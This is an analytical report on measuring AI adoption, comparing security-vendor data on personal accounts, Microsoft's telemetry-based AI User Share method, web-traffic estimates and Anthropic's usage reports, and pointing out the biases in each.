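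If a share p of users have personal accounts and send, on average, r times as many prompts as other users, personal accounts account for pr / (pr + 1 − p) of all prompts. With p at 47%, this is 73% when r is 3, 47% when r is 1, and 32%, Cyberhaven's figure, when r is 0.54.

Some value of r can reconcile almost any two estimates, so the explanation needs separate evidence, and the available evidence is mixed. In LayerX's data, ChatGPT users averaged about 1.9 times as many conversations as users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employees reach mostly through company accounts. (LayerX gives a ratio of 2.3, but that compares total conversations.) But Harmonic Security found that the average task took 7.1 minutes on ChatGPT Enterprise and 4.8 minutes on the free version.

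Timing explains the gap between Netskope's 47% of users and LayerX's 71.6% of connections at least as well. When LayerX published its figure in early 2025, Netskope's was 72%. By 2026, LayerX's had also fallen to 47%.

### Is personal-account use falling?

Data from Netskope, LayerX and Cyberhaven all show hidden use falling as a share of AI use at work. In Netskope's data, the share of AI users with company accounts rose from 25% to 62% in the year to October 2025. The share using both company and personal accounts rose from 4% to 9%, so by the end of that period 53% used only company accounts and 38% used only personal ones.

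The number of people using personal accounts still grew, because the number of AI users tripled over the same year. In the 1,000-person company from the previous section, AI users went from 50 to 150. At Netskope's percentages, the number using personal accounts went from 39 to about 70, or from 4% to 7% of the workforce. Allowing for rounding, the increase could be between 50% and 110%.

The fall in LayerX's figure for the personal share of AI use partly reflects a shift between products. Microsoft Copilot accounted for 4% of activity in the February 2025 report. In the 2026 data, Microsoft 365 Copilot accounted for 24% of conversations, 91% of them on company accounts. Without it and Google's Gemini Enterprise, the personal share in 2026 would be about 59%, so these two products explain roughly half of the fall from 71.6%. ChatGPT's personal share was 67% of access in October 2025 and 62%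 of conversations in 2026. Employers seem to have added company AI faster than employees gave up their own ChatGPT accounts.

### Who gets monitored

Every company in these data has bought monitoring software, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Some employers may have bought it because they suspected widespread personal use, which would make the figures too high for companies in general. The figures could also be too low, because employees who know their browser is monitored may switch to their phones. LayerX's customers are almost all medium and large enterprises, so its data are weak evidence about small firms, which may be less likely to buy company licences.

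Blocking could have a similar effect to monitoring. Netskope found that 90% of organisations block at least one AI application and 28% have real-time controls on personal ChatGPT accounts. Harmonic Security argues that broad blocks push AI use onto personal devices. This is plausible, but Harmonic offers no measurements of it, and its software only covers devices that are managed or have its program installed.

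Suppose a company has 100 AI users, 47 of them with personal accounts, and 20 of those 47 respond to a block by switching to their phones. The monitoring software now records 80 users, 27 of them with personal accounts, so the personal share falls from 47% to 34%. The employer would probably count this as progress, although everyone is using AI as much as before.

However, a move to phones can't explain the whole decline in the personal share in Netskope's data. It would lower that share without adding anyone to company accounts, but the number of people on company accounts rose about sevenfold (0.62 × 3 / 0.25). Much of the shift towards company accounts was therefore real, at least among Netskope's customers.

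### What workers say

Surveys can capture AI use on phones and use hidden from employers, if respondents are willing to admit to it. The National Cybersecurity Alliance and the software company CybSafe polled 6,500 people in seven countries. According to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, nearly two-thirds used AI tools and 43% shared sensitive workplace information with them without their employer's knowledge. The 43% refers to workers in the headline but seems to refer to AI users in the text, which would make it about 28% of all respondents.

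The wording also covers only part of hidden use. Someone who uses a private ChatGPT account to polish harmless emails shares nothing sensitive and so isn't counted in the 43%. An employer may also be unaware of AI use that the worker wasn't trying to hide. General questions about AI at work are too broad to isolate hidden use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) states that over a quarter of US workers report using ChatGPT for work, but this figure combines approved, unapproved and concealed use.

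The most dramatic claim comes from Project NANDA, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which described a "shadow AI economy". Harmonic's article on 22 million prompts gives two versions of the project's main finding. One is that employees at over 90% of organisations use AI tools, although only 40% of companies have bought official subscriptions. The other is that more than 90% of employees regularly use personal AI tools for work.

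The first version is compatible with quite modest use, while the second would make personal AI tools nearly universal. If 7% of workers use personal accounts, as in the Netskope calculation, and each does so independently, a company with 32 employees has a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.93^32). Harmonic Security describes the research as a study of over 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives. Such disclosures can't show how many employees use private accounts, and companies that publicise their AI projects may be unusual. Without knowing the sample and wording behind the 90%, a forecaster shouldn't use it as an adoption rate for workers.

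### What hidden use does to adoption figures for firms

A manager who doesn't know that employees use AI will probably report in a survey that the firm doesn't use it. This may explain some of the businesses where Census researchers found AI use by workers alone. The effect on the official adoption rate, about 18% of firms, could be large. If one in ten of the remaining firms had AI use that management hadn't noticed, counting those firms as adopters would raise the rate to 26%.

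Data from company accounts can also misrepresent which workers use AI. In Harmonic Security's data, legal and governance staff accounted for 32% of hours on enterprise plans but hardly appeared on free accounts. Sales and marketing staff accounted for 10% of hours on enterprise plans but 29% on free accounts.

Hidden use can also distort measured growth rates. When a firm buys licences for people who were already using private accounts, it is counted as a new adopter even if nobody works differently. In Netskope's data, the number of AI users tripled over a year while the number with company accounts rose about sevenfold, so anyone who could observe only company accounts would have overestimated the growth in users by a factor of about 2.5.

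## Can Windows telemetry show how many people use AI?

Windows logs record a visit to ChatGPT whether the visitor uses a company account or a personal one, and they cover homes as well as offices. Microsoft uses these logs to calculate AI User Share, its estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use AI tools. A person who sends a thousand requests counts once, so heavy users and software that sends frequent requests don't inflate the estimate as they do a security company's traffic total. But the logs mostly cover computers, and Microsoft infers phone use from other data.

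In the technical paper behind the estimates, Misra and colleagues summarise the method as a product of three factors:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

"Desktop" here includes laptops and tablets. The full calculation has more steps, and an imaginary country with 10 million working-age people shows what each one does.

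### From Windows logs to a desktop estimate

The calculation starts with the Windows users who visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. Misra and colleagues drop everyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, about three minutes a day. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), the 90 minutes include all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI. The technical paper mentions no minimum for AI use, so a single visit may be enough to count someone as a user.

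The filter probably raises the estimate. Suppose 1,000 users in the imaginary country share their data, and 300 of them rarely use their computers. If 20 of those 300 visited an AI site, and 280 of the other 700 did, the share of AI users is 30% without the filter and 40% with it. Filtering is reasonable because someone who opens a laptop twice a month may do everything else on a phone. But Microsoft then applies the 40% to everyone with a computer, including people who rarely go online on any device.

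Many Windows users also opt out of sending diagnostic data, and in parts of Europe the vast majority do. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, Misra and colleagues blend its result with the global one:

blended share = (a / A) × country's share + (1 − a / A) × global share

Here a is the country's opt-in rate and A is the global average. If the imaginary country's opt-in rate is half the average and the global share is 15%, its 40% share becomes 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15% = 27.5%.

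Blending makes estimates from small samples more stable, but it pulls a country's estimate towards the global average even when the sample is accurate. It also makes trends look smaller. If the country's own share rose from 40% to 50% and the global share stayed the same, the blended share would rise by only five points. A change in privacy settings can also look like a change in AI use. If the opt-in rate went from 50% to 60% of the global average, the blended share would rise from 27.5% to 30% even if nobody's AI use changed.

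Blending also doesn't correct for differences between people who share their data and people who don't. If companies switch off diagnostic data more often than households do, the estimates will underrepresent office use. The technical paper doesn't list opt-in rates by country, so readers can't tell which estimates rely mostly on local data and which rely mostly on the global average.

The next step is to estimate how many people have a computer. Microsoft counts active Windows devices and divides by Windows' share of PCs and tablets, which it takes from the web-analytics company StatCounter. If the imaginary country has 3 million Windows devices and Windows has 75% of the market, there are 4 million devices in all, or 0.4 per working-age person. This assumes Mac users are as likely to use AI as Windows users.

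Some countries have more than one device per person, so Misra and colleagues rescale the ratios:

access factor = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

Suppose the lowest ratio in the world is 0.05 and the 90th-percentile ratio is 1.05. The imaginary country's access factor is then 0.415, and its desktop AI share is 27.5% × 0.415 = 11.4%.

The access factor differs from the "share of population with a desktop device" given in the summary formula. A country at the 90th percentile gets a factor of 1. Misra and colleagues describe the percentile as a cap, so about a tenth of countries seem to be treated as if every working-age person had a PC or tablet. A country with five devices per 100 people gets 0.1, twice its actual ratio. The floor of 0.1 is meant to prevent unrealistically low estimates, but it makes the figures for countries with very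 few computers depend heavily on the choice of that constant.

The factor also depends on other countries. If the 90th-percentile ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.25, the imaginary country's factor would fall from 0.415 to about 0.36, which would lower its estimated AI use.

### Adding phones

To estimate AI use on phones, Microsoft multiplies the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, again from StatCounter. With a ratio of 1.5, the imaginary country's 11.4% on desktops implies 17.1% on phones. This assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split the rest of their internet use, which Misra and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to validate. The assumption could be wrong in either direction, since people may prefer to use a chatbot on a computer when working with documents, or on a phone for quick questions.

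When a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the average for its region, Microsoft replaces it with the regional average. This rule is meant to catch outliers, but it can reverse the order of two countries. Suppose the regional average is 1.5, which puts the threshold at 2.7, and two countries each have a desktop AI share of 5%. The country with a ratio of 2.6 gets a phone estimate of 13%, while the country with a ratio of 2.8 gets only 7.5%, even though its people rely on phones more.

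Finally, Microsoft adds the desktop share D and the mobile share M and subtracts the people who use AI on both:

AI User Share = D + M − D × M

For the imaginary country the overlap is just under 2%, which leaves a final estimate of 26.6%. Without blending it would have been 37.4%.

Multiplying the two shares gives the right overlap only if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. If 20% of people use AI on a computer and 20% use it on a phone, the formula gives a total of 36%. But if the same people do both, the true figure is 20%. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger than their estimate and say this could lead to a slight overestimation, but the error may be larger. If desktop and mobile shares were equal, each would have to be about 48% to produce a final figure of 73%. The true share could then be between 48%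 and 73%, depending on how many people use both.

### Results since 2025

| AI User Share | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
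| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The figures up to the first quarter of 2026 come from the technical paper and from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from news reports on the edition Microsoft published in September 2026, and these reports give different figures for the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) both give 73.3%. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1%, which was the first-quarter figure, so the site probably repeated an old number. Its headline also gives the rise in the world figure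 as 1%, when the rise was one percentage point, or 5.6%.

MediaPost's headline *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is also misleading. It presumably refers to the country's rank, which stayed at 21st. Microsoft's estimate of the share of Americans using AI rose by 1.7 points over the quarter, faster than the global share. At 33%, the estimate is still about half the adoption rate in the American surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab collects.

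Microsoft switched from half-years to quarters in 2026, which makes it hard to tell whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. The world figure rose by 1.2 points, then 1.5, then 1.0. If each figure is an average over its period, the midpoints are 6, 4.5 and 3 months apart, and the pace was 0.20 points a month at first and 0.33 in both later intervals. But Microsoft labels its first-quarter map "March 2026", which suggests that each figure may describe the end of its period. The intervals would then be 6, 3 and 3 months, and the pace would have risen from 0.20 to 0.50 before falling to 0.33. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to these four data points would get quite different results from the two readings.

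The starting point is also uncertain. Misra and colleagues pooled data going back to late 2024 for their country table, so its figures for the first half of 2025 partly describe an earlier period. Microsoft calculates that South Korea's share grew by 43% "since June 2025", but some of that growth may have happened before June.

These percentages are also easy to confuse with a larger figure. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* states that more than 1.2 billion people have used AI tools, while 15.1% of the world's roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64 is about 800 million. The larger figure can include people who tried AI once and stopped, and people outside that age range.

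### China after DeepSeek

The biggest change in the technical paper is in China, where AI User Share rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. The American share stayed at around 25%. China's 20% amounted to more than 195 million AI users, which Misra and colleagues describe as the most in the world. Their country table lists China at only 15.4% because it pools data since late 2024, while the 20% is a three-month average.

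The timing makes a real increase very likely, but its size is uncertain. Microsoft has limited data for parts of China, and its list of AI services omits the Chinese chatbot Doubao. A Doubao user who then tried DeepSeek would appear in the logs as a new AI user. People who switched from ERNIE Bot or Tongyi Qianwen, two other Chinese chatbots, wouldn't be miscounted this way because both are on the list.

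Misra and colleagues argue that the logs can show such changes within weeks or even days, unlike annual surveys. This may be true inside Microsoft, but outsiders have to wait much longer. The company published its figures for April to June 2026 on 21 September, 12 weeks after the quarter ended.

### Which comparisons hold up?

The method works best for tracking one country over time. If the opt-in rate, the access factor and the mobile ratio stay roughly constant, they affect the level of the estimate much more than the direction of change.

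In South Korea, for example, if the mobile ratio was 1 in the first half of 2025, the total share of 25.9% means that about 14% of people used AI on desktops. The total then rose to 40.6% in about a year. If the desktop share had not changed, the mobile ratio would have had to more than double, to 2.2, over that time. That is implausible, so most of the rise probably reflects more Koreans using AI. Microsoft attributes it partly to better Korean in OpenAI's GPT-5, but its main evidence is that usage surged after the release.

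Country rankings are much less reliable, especially where the estimates are close. In the first quarter of 2026 the United States had 31.3%, Denmark 31.2%, Germany 31.1% and Poland 31.0%. The United States rose from 24th to 21st by overtaking these three countries, with a lead of a few tenths of a point, and Microsoft wrote that it had "finally started to move up the national rankings". Blending alone could change the order. If the global share were 15%, a country with an opt-in rate a tenth below the global average would have its raw share of 40% cut to 37.5%. *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes Microsoft's later estimates for American states and counties, which rely on smaller samples than the national figure.

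Comparisons are weakest for countries where most people go online by phone. If a country has four times as much mobile traffic as desktop traffic, a desktop share of 3% becomes a total of 14.6%, and about four-fifths of that total comes from phones that Microsoft didn't observe.

The method also creates part of the measured link between AI use and national income. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and GDP per person, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But rich countries tend to have more computers, which gives them a higher access factor. If 30% of Windows users used AI in every country, the desktop share would still be 30% at the top of the access scale and 3% at the bottom. Higher mobile ratios in poorer countries would close only part of the gap. AI User Share may also flatten out among rich countries partly because the access factor is capped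 at 1, after which owning more computers can't raise a country's estimate. This is another reason not to treat the flattening as a ceiling on adoption.

Estimates of AI use in poor countries are much higher when Misra and colleagues divide AI User Share by the share of people online. In the 15 countries with the least internet access, an average of 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. They conclude that the main obstacle in these countries is internet access, not lack of demand. That may be right, but the floor of 0.1 could produce some of the difference. It raises the estimates for countries with few computers, and dividing by a small share of people online magnifies the increase.

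Microsoft uses a regional average for countries with too little data, so Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda all have the same figure, 6.37%, while Nigeria, Ghana and several of their neighbours all have 8.71%. Dividing Uganda's regional average by its rate of internet access implies that 66% of its internet users use AI, compared with 61% in Singapore. Misra and colleagues exclude such countries from their analysis of internet users, but the 66% is still in their country table, where a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement.

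Misra and colleagues' comparisons with outside data provide limited support for their estimates. They note that their top five countries also rank in the top 20 of several AI indices, but those indices cover things like government readiness as well as use. The World Bank's ranking by ChatGPT traffic agrees with theirs for some large economies but differs sharply for small ones. They also cite Google searches for "ChatGPT", which are unusually common in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, as confirming strong interest among internet users in developing countries. But their own estimates are only 12% of internet users in Sri Lanka and 16% in Peru, both below the 20% average for better-connected countries, so the search data contradict the telemetry for these two.

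### AI use that leaves no visit

The list of 19 services leaves out AI features built into other software and requests that a company's programs send through an API. As AI moves from chatbots into ordinary software, AI User Share could level off while the number of people using AI keeps rising.

The estimates also don't measure how much each person uses AI. Microsoft states in its first-quarter report that "intensity of use" increased in the leading countries, but its evidence is that 26 economies had passed 30%, which is only a count of countries with high adoption.

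The same report contains a much better sign of rising intensity, from GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code. The number of pull requests (proposals to change a program's code) associated with AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the world's AI User Share grew by less than a fifth, from 15.1% to 17.8%.

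## What can web analytics and internet infrastructure data show?

Microsoft starts with a set of computers and checks which AI sites they visit. Web-analytics companies instead estimate each site's total visits, and most claims about the relative popularity of chatbots rest on their figures. Semrush, a marketing-data company, estimated that ChatGPT had 5.5 billion visits in January 2026 and ranked fifth among the world's websites, according to BOL News' *Most visited websites in 2026 so far revealed* (2026). Semrush has no access to ChatGPT's servers and estimates visits from a sample of people's browsing.

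### From a browsing panel to an estimate of visits

Every day or two, outside data providers send Semrush the browsing records of millions of anonymous users. Such records often come from browser extensions whose terms allow the maker to pass on users' browsing history. Semrush removes anomalies and scales the sample up with a statistical model. Its competitor Similarweb combines similar records with data from partner organisations and from sites that share their own analytics.

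The companies use the sites that share their analytics to work out how far to scale up the panel. Suppose the panel records 2,000 visits to a newspaper's site in a month, and the newspaper's own analytics show 1 million. Each recorded visit then stands for 500 real ones, so 8,000 recorded visits to a chatbot become an estimate of 4 million. This assumes that the panel captures the same share of visits to the chatbot as to the newspaper. If people who install browser extensions use chatbots twice as much as other newspaper readers, the true figure is about 2 million. The companies' actual models are secret and more complicated, but they depend on a similar assumption.

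Traffic estimates can also change when their inputs change, even if people browse no more than before. Similarweb told customers in *Expanding Our Direct Measurement* that they might see more desktop visits in the UK and Japan because it had added sites that share their data.

| Publisher | One unit | Why it isn't a person |
|---|---|---|
| Semrush, Similarweb | A visit, meaning a session with at least one page view | One person can make many visits |
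| Semrush, Similarweb | A unique visitor | One person with a phone and a laptop can count twice |
| StatCounter | A page view on a member site | One visit can include many page views |
| Cloudflare | A place in a ranking | It gives an order but no quantity |

StatCounter supplies the ratios of mobile to desktop traffic that Microsoft uses. It counts page loads on websites whose owners have installed its code, rather than tracking a panel of users. If a phone user opens ten short pages while a laptop user reads one long one, phones get ten-elevenths of the traffic although each device has one user. Microsoft's estimate of AI use on phones has the same problem. StatCounter also publishes market shares for chatbots based on clicks from chatbots to its member sites, so a chatbot that shows many links will get a larger share than one that answers in full.

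Cloudflare ranks services using lookups of their site names, but the rankings don't show how far apart the services are. In Semrush's data for April 2025, for example, DeepSeek was the second most visited AI site but had only a fifteenth of ChatGPT's traffic, while Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, in third to fifth place, were within 14% of one another. A service can also climb a ranking while losing users if its rivals lose more.

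### The World Bank study

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, by World Bank economists Liu and Wang (2024), is the most detailed research based on such estimates. It uses monthly Semrush data, broken down by country, for the 40 most visited generative AI sites, and leaves out general sites with AI features, such as Bing. In March 2024 the 40 sites had nearly 3 billion visits, of which ChatGPT received 82.5%. ChatGPT's traffic fell by about 40% at weekends and came mostly from desktop computers, so Liu and Wang concluded that people use it mainly for work and study.

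They also found that among countries with similar populations, internet access and age structure, one with 10% higher GDP per person had about 5% more ChatGPT visits. That difference almost disappeared once they accounted for broadband, industry and skills. These are correlations, but they suggest that income matters largely because it pays for things like broadband and skills.

The finding that only 33% of ChatGPT's users were women is weaker evidence, because Semrush infers people's gender from their browsing rather than asking them. If its model classifies visitors to programming sites as men, it will miscount women who program, and chatbots may attract many such women.

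*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) extended the study to 60 sites and to the spring of 2025.

| Monthly visits (millions) | April 2024 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2,093 | 4,456 | +113% |
| DeepSeek | – | 296 | new |
| Gemini | 118 | 133 | +13% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 125 | +173% |
| Grok | – | 118 | new |
| Claude | 47 | 96 | +106% |
| Copilot | 37 | 88 | +138% |

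ChatGPT's visits grew by 113% because it had 42% more users and 50% more visits per user (1.42 × 1.50 = 2.13). In the traffic identity, the growth in users is mostly a rise in the share using AI, and the growth in visits per user a rise in acts per user. The average visit also lengthened from 7 to 15 minutes, so total time on the site rose about 4.5-fold. ChatGPT use therefore grew by 42%, 113% or about 350% in the same year, depending on whether it is measured by users, visits or time. The time figure is the least certain. Liu and colleagues suspect that chatbots lengthened visits partly by suggesting follow-up questions, and a forgotten browser tab may also count as a long visit.

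By April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries. Misra and colleagues object that internet users are the wrong denominator, because about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In low-income countries only 27% have it, so 0.7% of internet users is about 0.2% of the population. As a share of population, ChatGPT use is more than 100 times higher in the richest group than in the poorest, rather than about 36 times.

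The World Bank's figures for this gap differ. Its online atlas page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, puts ChatGPT visits per internet user in May 2025 at nearly 50 times as high in rich countries as in low-income ones. The paper cited on that page gives about 24 times for April. For upper-middle-income countries, the atlas gives a smaller gap than the paper, 3 times rather than 4.3. One month's growth can't explain differences this large, so the two sources probably use different averaging methods.

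### Why Brunei came second

Liu and Wang's first paper ranked countries by monthly ChatGPT visits per internet user. Brunei came second with 2.67, level with Singapore. St. Kitts and Nevis came 21st with 1.09, just ahead of Sweden. In a second ranking, by visits per working-age person, Brunei came first and Tuvalu, a Pacific state with about 10,000 people, came 13th.

Liu and Wang warn that virtual private networks (VPNs) can distort figures for small populations, particularly on islands. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the visit seems to come from the server's location. St. Kitts and Nevis has fewer than 50,000 people. If 40,000 of them are online, a ratio of 1.09 means about 44,000 visits a month. If a thousand foreigners each made 20 visits a month through a server there, they would account for almost half of that total, but the same 20,000 visits would be 0.004%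 of the American total.

Small samples could produce the same result without any VPNs. If a panel included one in a thousand internet users, it would have 40 members in St. Kitts and Nevis, and one member who opened ChatGPT 40 times a month would raise the national average by one visit per user. Similarweb is more confident in its estimates for websites with over 100,000 visits a month, and ChatGPT's traffic from St. Kitts and Nevis would be well below that.

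Heavy use in Brunei isn't absurd, since it is a rich country where many people speak English, but its old figure of 2.67 seems too high. That figure would still have earned Brunei a place in the 2025 paper's top 30, yet it isn't on the list. Liu and colleagues can't have excluded all small countries, because Malta, Andorra and Iceland are included, so Semrush's estimate for Brunei must have fallen while the world average doubled. Misra and colleagues avoid such cases by grouping countries with fewer than 2 million people into regions.

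Singapore's figures also look high. According to the 2025 paper, 75% of Singapore's internet users used ChatGPT in April 2025, while Microsoft estimated that 59% of working-age people there used any AI tool in the first half of that year. The two populations differ slightly, but people with several devices and foreigners using VPN servers in Singapore probably explain more of the gap.

### Revisions to past data

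Web-analytics companies sometimes replace their old figures when they change their methods. Similarweb replaced 37 months of data in 2019, and Liu and colleagues warn that Semrush also revises its history. Liu and colleagues downloaded fresh data for the 2025 paper, so comparing the two World Bank papers gives an idea of how large the revisions can be.

The first paper put ChatGPT at about 500 million monthly users by the spring of 2023, while the second puts it at 378 million for April 2023, a quarter fewer. Estonia had 2.12 visits per internet user in March 2024 in the first paper and 1.1 in April 2024 in the second. Five Chinese chatbots (Ernie Bot, Kimi, Tongyi Qianwen, iFlytek Spark and Doubao) together had 4.4 million visits in the first paper's data for March and 27 million in the second's for April. Some of them may have been growing fast, but a sixfold rise in one month is more likely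 to come from a revision to the data.

The new data contradict one of the study's best-known findings, the first paper's report that middle-income countries produced more than half of ChatGPT's traffic in March 2024. In the new data for April 2024, those countries account for 45% of visits to the leading AI sites, and high-income countries account for 55%. The World Bank moved Russia into the high-income group in 2024, but this probably explains little of the change, because Russia had less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic. The version of the first paper published in *World Development* in 2026 still has the old result, which the economics blog post *Who on earth has been using generative AI?* (2026) quotes.

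Revisions also affect comparisons between ChatGPT and Google. The first paper reports 165 billion visits to Google in March 2024, about 70 times as many as to ChatGPT. The second reports 105 billion in July 2025, about 20 times as many, but finds no perceptible decline in Google's traffic. Semrush must have lowered its estimates for Google. At 165 billion visits, Google would still have had about 32 times ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025.

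A forecaster should take a whole series from a single download and note the date. Checking someone else's series is harder, because the World Bank can't release the Semrush figures it licensed.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The best test would compare the estimates for an AI site with its own server logs, but AI companies rarely publish those. On other websites, Similarweb's figures for visits and visitors tend to be lower than those of Google Analytics, which counts visits with code on the site. The gap is fairly systematic, so an analyst who knows the true figure for one site can correct the estimates for similar ones. Google Analytics is imperfect too, and Similarweb found that two tools installed on the same site can differ by up to 30%. Similarweb expects its estimates to follow the same trend as a site's own data, but not to match its level.

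Liu and Wang (2025), in a revised version of *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, checked Semrush's data against Google searches. When searches for "ChatGPT" in a country were 10% higher, visits were about 6% higher and users about 4% higher. This supports using the data to track trends. But the test compares each country only with itself over time, so it can't show whether Brunei really used ChatGPT more than Sweden. Liu and Wang also found similar patterns in Similarweb's data for large sites, but both companies rely on browsing panels and could share the same errors.

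Sensor Tower's figures suggest that Semrush's count of ChatGPT visits could be wrong by a factor of two. Semrush's monthly figures imply a total of only about 60 billion visits in 2025, but Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 60 billion more visits in 2025 than in 2024. Both figures can be right only if ChatGPT had almost no visits in 2024. If ChatGPT's visits grew by 86%, the rate Sensor Tower reports for AI assistants in general, Sensor Tower's total for 2025 would be about 130 billion.

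Trends can be unreliable too when they depend on single months. In Semrush's figures, visits to Gemini rose by 13% in the year to April 2025 but by 182% in the year to May 2025. The rates differ so much because visits fell from 118 million in April 2024 to about 66 million in May 2024, then rose from 133 million in April 2025 to 187 million in May 2025. Comparing averages over several months would be much safer.

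### Crawlers, bots and agents

AI companies use programs called crawlers to copy web pages, either to train models or to look something up for a user. Cloudflare publishes figures on crawler traffic, but these don't directly measure AI use. If a company copies the web twice as often to train its models, its training crawler traffic doubles even if people use AI no more than before. Traffic from pages fetched to answer users is closer to a measure of use, but one question may require ten pages and another none.

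Agents that browse on a user's behalf cause a different error. An agent comparing hotel prices might load 50 pages in an ordinary browser, and StatCounter could record them as 50 page views by a person. That would shift the mobile and desktop shares towards whichever device type the agent appears to use. On the chatbot's own site, the same job may appear as a single visit. Scripts that open a chatbot automatically can also inflate its traffic. Browsing panels are less exposed to this because they mostly follow people's own browsers, and Semrush's data cleaning presumably removes some of the rest.

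### Apps, coding tools and the plateau of 2023

Web estimates miss a growing part of AI use. A programmer who runs Claude inside a code editor may never open Claude's website, so Claude's 96 million visits are a poor measure of how much people use it. The 60 sites in the 2025 paper include v0.dev, a coding tool that runs in the browser, but the data don't cover programs that use a model through an API. Liu and colleagues expect API use and website traffic to diverge further but have no data to measure this.

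It is unclear how fully Semrush's data cover phone apps. The first World Bank paper describes app traffic as part of the data, but the second includes it only where Semrush can observe it and lists mobile apps among the gaps. The shift to apps affects the whole web. Time spent on websites fell by 5% in 2025, and Sensor Tower attributes the decline in several large markets partly to apps, according to Digital Today.

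Flat website traffic can be misleading when people can also use a service through an app. Visits to ChatGPT's website reached 2.5 billion in May 2023, when OpenAI launched its phone app, then dropped to about 2 billion and stayed near that level into 2024. Liu and Wang suggested that ChatGPT might have reached much of its potential market. But downloads of the app rose rapidly after the launch, so some use had probably moved from the website to phones. Liu and Wang found that Semrush's mobile data followed a similar pattern to the downloads after October 2023, but this comparison doesn't cover the app's first months.

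Use was also growing on the website itself. In the revised data, users rose by only 3% between April 2023 and April 2024, but visits per user rose by 31%. Over the following year, users rose by 42% and total visits more than doubled. An S-curve fitted in early 2024 with a ceiling of 2 billion visits a month would have been too low by more than half within about a year.

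## What do AI companies' own usage records show?

An AI company can count the requests on its own servers, so it doesn't need a panel to estimate how much people use its chatbot. Outsiders depend on the statistics the company publishes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic still collected the data.

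### How a conversation becomes a statistic

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), used a random sample of 1 million chatbot conversations from 4 to 11 August 2025. The sample covered the free and Pro plans and excluded conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible violations of its rules. A second sample contained 1 million API records from customers who accounted for about half of the use of Anthropic's own API.

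Claude then matches each record to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. A conversation about a faulty web page might match "modify existing software to correct errors", which belongs to computer and mathematical occupations. The match doesn't show that the user works in one of those occupations, since a student with the same problem would get the same match.

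Claude also labels conversations by how the user worked with it. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth ("directive" use in the Index) or only reports results back until the task is done. It counts as augmentation if the user learns something, refines a draft with Claude or asks it to check their work.

To protect privacy, Anthropic publishes only group totals. Appel and colleagues dropped any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts, which removes much of the detail for small countries. Malta had 283 conversations in the sample, so a task had to make up more than 5% of them to appear.

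The results from usage records are shares of conversations, which can differ from shares of work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spent 27.6% of their time on it.

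### Changes between editions

The table combines figures from Appel and colleagues with those from two later editions by Anthropic, one covering November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and the other a week in February 2026.

| Share of records | Jan 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: all automation | 41% | 49% | 45% | – |
| Chat: directive use | 27% | 39% | 32% | – |
| Chat: ten most common tasks | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
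| API: ten most common tasks | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Chat: computer and mathematical tasks | 37% | 36% | 34% | 35% |
| API: computer and mathematical tasks | – | 44% | 46% | – |

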